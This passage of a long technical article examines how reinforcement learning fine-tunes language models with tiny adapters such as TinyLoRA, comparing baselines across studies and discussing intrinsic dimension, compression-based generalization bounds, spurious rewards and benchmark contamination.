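This fits a trend that Morris and colleagues found on GSM8K across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best score. They suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. The trained models they name have at most 8 billion parameters, so that is a long extrapolation.

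Llama models improved less than Qwen models with the same number of trained parameters. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, training 100 parameters gave 60% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. The team estimates that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama for the same performance, and mentions that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

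### What did the untrained model score?

The baseline is 76% in the GSM8K experiment and 88.2% in the table, although the model has the same name in both. Training thirteen parameters therefore adds either 15 points or 3.6 points, depending on the baseline.

Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows of the table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports those numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model that the developers trained further to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table may therefore compare two different models.

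The developers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct report a GSM8K score of 91.6% in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, retested the model and got 91.7% when it always chose the most likely token and 90.9% when it sampled. So with thirteen trained parameters, the model only reaches the score that others report for it with none. Something in Morris and colleagues' set-up, perhaps the prompt or the exact-match check, seems to have lowered the untrained model's score by about 15 points, and the training may have mostly made up that loss. The 95% with 120 parameters is above the published score, so part of the improvement is probably real.

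Llama's 85% may be a similar case. The technical report lists 84.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, if that is the Llama model the team used.

The results on harder problems are just as difficult to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues' greedy-decoding scores for the untrained Instruct model average 51.4 over the same six benchmarks, slightly more than the 50.1 in the thirteen-parameter row. If that row comes from the Instruct model, training thirteen parameters added nothing measurable, but if Morris and colleagues trained the base model, most of the ten-point improvement could be real. The two studies may have used different prompts and answer checkers, so a difference of a point or two means little.

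The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The abstract lists the model's size as 8 billion parameters, but the experiments use the 7B model, which has 7.6 billion. One passage reports 94.7% with thirteen parameters for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, but refers to a graph for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table lists a starting score of 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model, but elsewhere the team describes reaching 70% as an improvement of more than ten points.

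The comparison between GRPO and SFT is more reliable, because both started from the same 76% in the same set-up. But if most of the missing points were lost to formatting, the comparison mainly measures how efficiently each method fixes formatting and provides little evidence about learning to reason.

### Ten models, 2,098 runs

Kulkarni and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a much broader test in October 2026. They did 2,098 training runs on ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their version of TinyLoRA shares every coefficient across the whole model but draws separate random matrices for each weight matrix. They set the learning rate with a formula instead of searching for the best one. They note that their scores may not match those from Morris and colleagues' best settings.

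They measured accuracy in two ways. The first used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so the model gives one fixed answer to each problem. In the second, the model sampled its answers, as it does during GRPO, and they averaged accuracy over four of them. The table shows GSM8K scores before training and the change after GRPO with 16 trained parameters, the setting closest to thirteen.

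| Model | Sampled, untrained | Change | Greedy, untrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9 | +12.7 | 88.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.4 | +18.4 | 68.8 | +7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.9 | +0.1 | 91.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.6 | +6.2 | 56.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.6 | +14.1 | 41.5 | +28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.9 | +2.5 | 73.9 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 | +2.8 | 43.9 | +0.7 |
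| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | −0.3 | 22.4 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.5 | −0.3 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.2 | +3.6 | 28.7 | +4.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in Morris and colleagues' headline result, did not improve. It had little room to improve, since even a rank-32 LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised its sampled score on MATH-500 by only 2.9 points. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on harder MATH problems and used GSM8K only as a test, so this was not a direct repeat of the headline experiment.

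Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12.7 points when it sampled its answers, but by almost nothing when it decoded greedily. Before training, its greedy answers were already right 88% of the time, but its sampled answers only 65%. Training mostly made the sampled answers more reliable. The pattern is similar on MATH-500, with gains of 14.3 points for sampled answers and 3.7 for greedy ones.

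This also affects the borrowed rows in Morris and colleagues' table. Zeng and colleagues decoded greedily before training and sampled afterwards, so their 88.2% and 91.7% were measured differently. By Kulkarni and colleagues' measurements, a sampled baseline would have been more than 20 points lower. The same training can look like a large improvement or hardly any, depending on the decoding method.

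Outside the Qwen family, 16 parameters did little. One might blame the rewards, because the training problems were very hard for these models. Llama, Mistral and the two DeepSeek models solved only 1% to 6% of them at first, and in 83% to 97% of the groups all four attempts got the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. But a rank-32 LoRA adapter, trained on the same problems, raised the greedy GSM8K score by 18.9 points for Llama and 19.4 for Mistral. The rewards were good enough to teach those models a lot. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that, for Llama and Mistral, the random directions available to TinyLoRA apparently did not include a useful one. (DeepSeek-7B gained little even with LoRA.)

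Some of the improvements also have simple causes. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often repeated the same text until it hit the length limit. Stopping this repetition accounts for part of the model's large gains, and a change along a single TinyLoRA direction can be enough to stop it.

### Searching without gradients

With only a few numbers to set, training doesn't need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues' method, LlMBO, uses Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding the best settings of something that takes a lot of computation to test. LlMBO picks values for the coefficients, has the model answer 256 random training problems and counts the right answers. A statistical model then estimates how the pass rate depends on the coefficients, and LlMBO uses that estimate to choose the next values.

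LlMBO overtook GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 completions (sampled or greedy answers), averaged across the four families of 7- to 8-billion-parameter models and adapters with one, two and four parameters. A typical GRPO run generated 101,000 completions.

The comparison somewhat favors LlMBO. The 2,000 completions exclude another 4,096 used to test 16 settings before the search begins. GRPO was also easy to beat, since it had raised greedy accuracy by only about one point, and it trained on sampled answers while LlMBO could optimize greedy accuracy directly. When both optimized sampled accuracy, LlMBO was still ahead by 0.6 to 1.4 points on GSM8K, averaged over one base model from each family.

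LlMBO also uses very little of the information in the rewards. For each setting it keeps one whole number between 0 and 256, which carries at most about 8 bits. It had tested about 24 settings, including the first 16, by the time it overtook GRPO, so it had received at most about 192 bits. A full run of about 500 settings comes to about 4,000 bits. GRPO's rewards could have carried up to 101,000 bits, but its results with one to four parameters were no better. The number of reward bits evidently did not limit learning at this scale.

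The advantage fades once there are eight or more parameters. With 256 parameters, LlMBO scored 4.7 points lower than GRPO on sampled MATH-500 answers, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A few hundred tests are enough to explore a handful of dimensions but not 256, whereas a gradient gives the direction to move in all of them at once.

### A robot that lifts higher

TinyLoRA can also change behaviour unrelated to mathematics. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, a November study from Carnegie Mellon University, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) used it on a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. They rewarded the robot for carrying objects higher while still completing its task. The reward was a continuous score, so an episode could carry more than one bit of information.

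With 256 trained parameters, GRPO made the robot carry a bowl 85 mm higher in one training task and 44 mm higher in the other, and the robot still succeeded 93% of the time. An evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps the best, added 120 and 135 mm with 92% success. Training only eight parameters had little effect with either method.

The same updates damaged other skills. On eight tasks not used in training, the success rate fell from 96% to 54% after GRPO and to 24% after the evolutionary search. Scaling the GRPO update to 60% of its size brought success on those tasks back to 93% and kept about half of the extra height. For the same loss of success, larger adapters usually gave more height, at least up to a point. Tcheng and Zhu ran each setting only once, but their results suggest that an adapter big enough to change a behaviour may still be too small to change it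 without disturbing others.

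## Is this the same finding as the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning?

In 2020, before the argument about bits per episode, researchers at Facebook adapted a language model to a new task by training about 200 parameters with ordinary supervised learning. Sparse rewards therefore cannot be the only reason that training so few parameters works. But most of their tasks were classification, where a label often carries no more information than a reward, so the result is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems.

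### Training in a random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a toy problem. A list of 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred numbers add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, one can change the numbers in 990 independent directions without violating a condition. The number of remaining directions, ten, is the problem's *intrinsic dimension*.

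Nobody can list the conditions that a neural network's weights must satisfy, so the team estimated their number by experiment. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the $D$ starting weights and $z$ contains $d$ trained numbers. The program fills the matrix $P$ with random numbers before training and then leaves it fixed. Each number in $z$ therefore moves all the weights at once along one random direction. The team trained $z$ with a small $d$ and repeated the experiment with larger ones until the network reached 90% of the score that ordinary training gives. A threshold of 100% was impractical, because tiny differences in accuracy changed the result a lot. On the toy problem, solutions appeared at $d = 10$, as they should.

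| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
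| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing the video game Pong from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

For the last three tasks, which are reinforcement learning, the team used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and compares the total rewards of whole episodes. The humanoid task needed about as many dimensions as supervised learning of digits. The control tasks ranged from 4 to 6,000 dimensions, even though each episode supplied one total score in all of them. In these experiments, the dimension depended much more on the task than on the type of training.

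### Pretrained language models

All the networks in the table started from random weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to models already trained on large amounts of text. The largest of their main test models, RoBERTa-Large, has about 355 million weights. A random matrix for just 1,000 directions would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used the Fastfood transform, which produces suitable random directions without storing the matrix. They also used a few of the $d$ trained numbers to scale each layer separately, which lowered the dimension in most cases and never raised it.

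The two main tasks were to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether two questions do (QQP). MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs and QQP about 363,000.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

To see what pretraining contributes, the team retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling as pretraining went on, although pretraining used none of the task data. Easy tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews, had lower dimensions than hard ones throughout.

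Larger models also tended to need fewer dimensions, although this comparison covered eight families of existing models that differed in more than size. Li and colleagues had found that size had almost no effect in networks trained from scratch. Across 20 networks for MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the dimension by a factor of only 1.33. So the advantage of larger language models probably comes from what they learn in pretraining. Morris and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters with GRPO.

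### Why random directions can work

Only 200 random directions out of 355 million can lead to a good solution if the set of good weights extends in nearly every direction. In three dimensions, a random line will almost certainly miss a given line, but a random plane will almost certainly cross it. More generally, in $D$ dimensions, a random flat subspace of dimension $d$ will almost certainly cross a given flat set of dimension $s$ if $d + s$ is at least $D$.

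Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) extended this reasoning to curved sets in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*. They replaced $s$ with a measure of how wide the set of good weights looks from the starting point. In their experiments with small image networks, the chance of success jumped from near 0 to near 1 as $d$ passed a threshold. The threshold fell when they trained all the weights for a few steps before switching to the random subspace. The set looks wider from a closer starting point, and pretraining may lower the dimension for the same reason.

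Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, derive a more exact prediction for a bowl-shaped loss. The required dimension depends on how steeply the bowl curves in each direction and on where the solution lies relative to the starting point, so it can differ between two problems with the same curvature and the same distance to the solution.

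None of these formulas contains the number of bits in the training signal. That number could matter indirectly, because the data determine the shape of the bowl, but the geometry allows a low dimension whether the signal is dense or sparse.

### Counting the labels

Each MRPC label is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit, and the labels in the whole training set carry at most 3,700 bits. The rewards in the thirteen-parameter run could carry 90,000 bits. Fine-tuning on MRPC thus provides about as little information as reinforcement learning with a verifier, and its low dimension is what we would expect from Thinking Machines' argument.

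The sizes fit less well. At 2 bits per parameter, storing all the labels would take 1,850 parameters for MRPC and about 180,000 for QQP, but RoBERTa-Large needed 207 and 774. QQP has 98 times as many labels as MRPC but needed less than four times as many parameters. RoBERTa-Base needed the same number of parameters for both tasks. As with TinyLoRA, the models needed far fewer parameters than the bit count implies.

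An experiment by Li and colleagues shows when the number of bits does matter. They took a network with an intrinsic dimension of 750 on MNIST and trained it on the same 50,000 images with randomly shuffled labels. It then needed 190,000 dimensions to get 90% of the training labels right. There are as many shuffled labels as true ones, and each label, taken alone, has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty in both cases. But the network can learn a rule that produces the true labels, while it has to store the shuffled ones.

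For the shuffled labels, the intrinsic dimension is close to what we would expect from a capacity estimate. Getting 90% of random ten-way labels right takes at least 2.5 bits per label, or 127,000 bits in total. That is 0.67 bits per dimension, close to the 0.78 bits per parameter that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured on random labels. But when training mostly teaches a rule, the number of labels or rewards is a poor predictor of the number of parameters needed.

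### Long answers as training targets

MRPC and QQP cannot show how many parameters a dense signal needs. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this for SFT on GSM8K in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model on solutions to the same problems written in 14 styles. For each style, they looked for the smallest LoRA adapter that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. The table shows seven of the styles. The second column gives the average number of bits needed to encode a solution with the untrained model, converted from the paper's figures.

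| Style of solution | Bits per solution | Trained parameters needed | Test accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66 | 5.2 billion | 14.9% |
| Equations only | 129 | 533 million | 44.6% |
| One or two sentences | 168 | 3.9 million | 59.0% |
| Program that a computer runs | 189 | 1.5 million | 62.8% |
| Free-form, by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma | 234 | 2.1 million | 67.5% |
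| Free-form, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 825 | 2.6 million | 66.7% |
| One or two sentences plus eight irrelevant steps | 1,897 | 2.0 billion | 23.0% |

(The first figure exceeds the size of the model because LoRA at full rank trains two large matrices in place of one.)

Learning from data with more bits did not require more parameters. Gemini's solutions contain twelve times as many bits as the bare answers, but the model learned from them with a two-thousandth of the parameters. To produce a bare answer, the model must do the whole calculation at once, while a worked solution breaks it into steps that the model can largely do already. Consistency also mattered, since the number of parameters needed rose from 2.1 million to 257 million when half of the free-form Gemma solutions led to wrong answers.

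Even the best styles needed more than a million parameters, compared with 13 to a few hundred for GRPO with TinyLoRA. That comparison is unfair to SFT, because the smallest adapter in the search was a rank-1 LoRA on two attention matrices per block, which has hundreds of thousands of parameters. Morris and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it used the same adapters for both methods, and SFT needed about as many parameters there as in the search.

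The two kinds of training also differ when no adapter is used. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) started from models in which all weights had been trained and kept only the strongest rank-1 component of each matrix's change. After reinforcement learning, these components retained nearly all the improvement in reasoning, whereas after SFT or distillation, retaining it took more components per matrix.

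Reinforcement learning therefore seems to need fewer dimensions than SFT on mathematics, but the number of bits may not be the reason. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, training on solutions to which the untrained model assigned higher probability per token generally led to better accuracy and needed smaller adapters. In reinforcement learning the model writes the solutions itself, so it already assigns them high probability.

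The 90% threshold also works poorly for models that are already good at the task, because it is a share of the final score rather than of the improvement. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches 95% on GSM8K after training, so the threshold is 85.5%. Its developers report 91.6% without further fine-tuning, which would make the intrinsic dimension zero.

### Dimensions and bits

A dimension is one number that training can adjust. It can hold many bits or hardly any, depending on how precisely it must be stored. Li and colleagues note that the number of dimensions and the number of bits differ only by a constant factor if every number has the same precision, for example 32 bits.

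In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) lowered the precision of the coordinates. They trained image networks in a random subspace, rounded each coordinate to one of a few learned levels, and gave common levels shorter codes. If the levels have an entropy of $H$ bits per coordinate, the $d$ coordinates take about $dH$ bits, plus a small amount for the list of levels.

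The two measures can rank updates differently. The 207 numbers used to fine-tune RoBERTa on MRPC take up 6,624 bits at 32 bits each. An adapter that Zhu, Alur and Kang trained for programming has 3,984 numbers, about nineteen times as many, but takes up only 3,426 bits after rounding.

The dimension also depends on the choice of subspace. If the subspace is the straight line from the starting weights to the weights after full fine-tuning, every task has dimension 1, because training a single number, the distance along the line, is enough to reach full performance. All the information is then in the direction of the line, which takes billions of numbers to specify for a large model. A random subspace avoids this problem because a short random seed is enough to reproduce it.

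Most practical choices lie between these extremes. Larsen and colleagues built subspaces from the gradients of an earlier training run and needed fewer dimensions than with random subspaces. Lotfi and colleagues adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 and did better when the random directions changed only the normalization settings and the output layer, but the same restriction failed when they trained from scratch. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), the measured dimension also varies with the optimizer and the error allowed, and networks with most of their weights removed often needed fewer parameters than random subspaces did.

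TinyLoRA takes its directions from the pretrained weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, these directions contain about 5 million numbers, but anyone who has the model can compute them, so they add nothing to the size of the update. The 208 bits therefore describe the update only to someone who already has Qwen. RoBERTa's 207 numbers also describe changes to pretrained weights, so they too require the original model, although their directions are random. Aghajanyan and colleagues likewise interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who has the pretrained model.

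### A guarantee for short updates

Dimension and bits come together in theorems about *generalization*, which here means how well accuracy on the training problems carries over to new ones. Suppose someone fixes an update before seeing the $m$ training problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its accuracy on them exceeds its true accuracy by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Training, however, chooses the update after seeing the problems, and one of the many candidates may look good by luck. There are $2^C$ updates of $C$ bits, so the probability that any of them looks too good by $t$ is at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

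$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A short update generalizes because there are few others that training could have picked instead.

Zhu and colleagues extend this to updates of varying length and to models that sample their answers. Let $\hat R$ be the average accuracy on the training problems, with $n$ sampled answers for each, and $R$ the true accuracy on new problems from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update satisfies

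$$R \ge \hat R - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that allows more error for updates that seemed less likely in advance. Here, longer updates count as less likely.

For the thirteen-parameter adapter, $C$ is 208, $m$ is 7,500, and $\delta$ is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The three terms in the numerator are then 144.2, 10.7 and 3.7. Their sum divided by 15,000 is 0.0106, and the square root is 0.103. If the adapter got 91% of the training problems right, averaged over very many answers to each, its accuracy on new problems would be at least 80.7%. With four answers per problem, the gap would be 15.4 points instead of 10.3.

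The guarantee requires that the method for turning bits into weights does not depend on the training problems. Picking the best of three random seeds would add $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. A more serious difficulty is that Qwen's pretraining data may have included some of the 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The starting model would then depend on them, and the guarantee would not apply.

The theorem gives no useful information for a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model. The adapter's 2.5 million parameters take up 40 million bits at 16 bits each, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 4,300 percentage points on the gap, which can never exceed 100. The bound is below 100 points only if the update takes up less than about 21,600 bits, or 0.009 bits per parameter. Getting the bound down to 10 points at 16 bits per parameter would require about 1.4 billion training problems. Rank-1 adapters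 may still generalize well, but the theorem can't guarantee it from their size.

Aghajanyan and colleagues derived an earlier bound in which the gap grows as $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the bits per dimension are treated as a constant. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, $C$ is the number of dimensions times the average number of bits in each, so an update can take few bits to describe because it has few dimensions or because each one needs little precision.

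Neither bound depends on the number of reward bits. If we replaced $C$ in the formula with the 90,000 bits of the thirteen-parameter run, the bound on the gap would be over 200 points. The limit of one bit per episode is therefore too loose to explain why the adapter generalizes, and the 208-bit limit on the update explains it much better.

### Four domains

Zhu and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen3.5-4B, using small adapters distilled from larger ones trained with rewards. The teacher's adapter had rank 64. The student had 16 TinyLoRA coefficients for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 trained numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The last column of the table shows the theorem's results at 95% confidence, computed from 64 answers to each of 4,096 randomly chosen training problems. Using this sample instead of the full training set adds 2.2 points to each gap.

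| Domain | Training problems | Bits in the update | Bits per trained number | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

In programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the coefficients ended up at a single level close to zero, which is why those updates are so short. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model gave no useful guarantee at any level of rounding.

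The compression bound is a roundabout way to check a model. Testing the finished adapter on 4,096 fresh problems would guarantee its accuracy to within about 2 points, whatever the adapter's size. But Lotfi and colleagues point out that bounds based on held-out data can be tight without explaining why a model generalizes. The compression bound does offer an explanation, which is that the update is too short to hold the training answers.

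On mathematics, the small adapter earned about 10% more reward when Zhu and colleagues trained it with distillation than when they trained it directly on rewards, and leaving out distillation lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average. The adapter had the same capacity in both cases, so the token-level grades must have helped training find better settings for it.

The tiny adapter in the distillation experiment learned from a much denser signal than rewards provide, which suggests that sparse rewards are not the only reason tiny adapters work. SFT is also dense, and tiny adapters did poorly with it in Morris and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that the model writes the training text in distillation and reinforcement learning, but not in SFT. The two experiments suggest that who writes the training text affects the required adapter size more than the number of bits in the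 grades does. They do not settle the matter, because they used different models and adapter sizes, and the distillation teacher had learned from rewards.

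## If the reward carries so little, where does the improvement come from?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text that it wrote itself. A simple explanation for why it improves is that the model could already do most of what the training seems to teach. On this *selection account*, pretraining supplies the abilities and the reward selects among them.

Picking one of the strategies a model already has takes few bits. If the model has 1,000 strategies for a kind of problem, identifying the best one takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), even if the model needed billions of words of pretraining to acquire them. Finding it can still take about 1,000 episodes if only one strategy works and the model tries them at random. This explanation also fits GRPO's failure to learn the planted secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiment, since the model hardly ever produced those answers by itself.

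*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) describes a case with just two strategies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 61% of those answers right, against 28% of the answers without code. Reinforcement learning raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," without reinforcement learning, raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from training on correct answers.

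The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model does better without code. Reinforcement learning taught it to stop writing code, and 94% of its improvement came from the problems on which it made that switch.

Identifying the better of two strategies takes one bit of information. Suppose an observer knows that one strategy succeeds 61% of the time and the other 28%, but not which is which. One reward then provides only 0.08 bits about the answer, so the observer needs more than a dozen rewards, and a training run supplies many thousands.

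### Success within many attempts

If training only selects, the untrained model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

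$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 1\%$, this is 72% for 128 attempts.

For mathematics, the team compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During training, average accuracy rose while pass@256 fell.

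Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its average accuracy is 5%, but its pass@128 is nearly 100%. If the trained model always solves the first problem and never the second, average accuracy rises to 50% and pass@128 falls to 50%.

With so many attempts, a model might also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23.

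A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so whether it can "already" solve a problem is a matter of degree. A solution with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits away from the model, so one that appears once in 1,000 attempts is about 10 bits away, and one that appears once in a trillion is about 40. A test with $k$ attempts can find solutions up to about $\log_2 k$ bits away. Yue and colleagues used up to about 1,000 attempts, so their results place most of the trained models' solutions within roughly 10 bits of the base model.

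*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterward. The untrained model could already solve these problems when it sampled its answers. It was correct 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same result. Training on a different single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, raised accuracy to 74.0% at the best checkpoint.

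The sail run trained on one problem, with 1,024 attempts at each step, and had made 1.9 million attempts by its best checkpoint. Together, the rewards for those attempts give very little information about the verifier, which accepted only the answer 12.8. The untrained model already gave that answer 6.3% of the time, so an observer who starts from the model's own odds gains log₂(1/0.063), or about 4 bits, by learning that 12.8 is the accepted answer. The observer can then predict every later reward.

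The accepted answer was less accurate than 12.7, which is close to the exact value and which the untrained model gave 58% of the time. The table shows the results when the team changed the accepted answer or removed the reward. Their training also included an *entropy term*, which encourages varied output regardless of the reward.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500, best checkpoint |
|---|---|
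| None | 36.0% |
| Accepted answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Accepted answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Accepted answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Accepted answer 929,725 | 64.4% |
| Accepted answer 12.8, no entropy term | 71.8% |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4% |

The model practically never answers 929,725, so nearly all the rewards and advantages in that run were 0. The 28-point gain must have come mostly from the entropy term, which produced about the same gain by itself.

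Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but accuracy on test problems kept rising long afterwards. By then the rewards within almost every group were identical, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Without the entropy term, improvement largely stopped at about step 150. The later gains therefore seem to have come from the entropy term rather than the reward.

Wang and colleagues note that much of the improvement may come from better formatting, whether the model is trained on one problem or the full set. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its average over six benchmarks only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training it on the full set raised the average to 19.8%.

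### Rewards without information

Shao and colleagues replaced the correct answers with less and less useful substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | What the reward reveals about the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | Whether the model's answer is right |
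| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | Nothing that the model could not work out |
| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 | Only that this answer is wrong |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | Nothing |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 | Nothing |

The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for a binary reward, but no mutual information with correctness. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the rewards are random and nothing else in training depends on the verifier, replacing the verifier with one that gives completely different answers would not change the probability of any training run. The 21.4 points therefore cannot come from information about correctness in the rewards.

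GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random it pushes half of the answers down. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too, so rewarding mostly correct answers doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, barely improved or got worse under random and wrong-answer rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains nearly vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected. Rewarding correct answers clearly helped there, while the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

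### Memorized problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the improvement to contaminated test data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set, when given the same share of the text.

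The starting score was also misleadingly low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 without the official chat template, and most of the gain from reinforcement learning only raised its score to that level.

To rule out memorization, the team generated random arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on 700 of them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers destroyed the model's performance. The comparison is not quite even, because the correct reward can carry more than one bit. The answers had long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the team gave the correct reward as a score between 0 and 1 based on how close the answer was.

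Contamination explains why Qwen2.5 could easily produce the right answers, but not how random rewards could make it do so more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

### Clipping and entropy

Shao and colleagues suspected *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO, and made it their main explanation in a February 2026 revision of their paper. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping blocks updates that would push it further away but allows those that would bring it back. With random advantages, the updates therefore pull that probability back on average.

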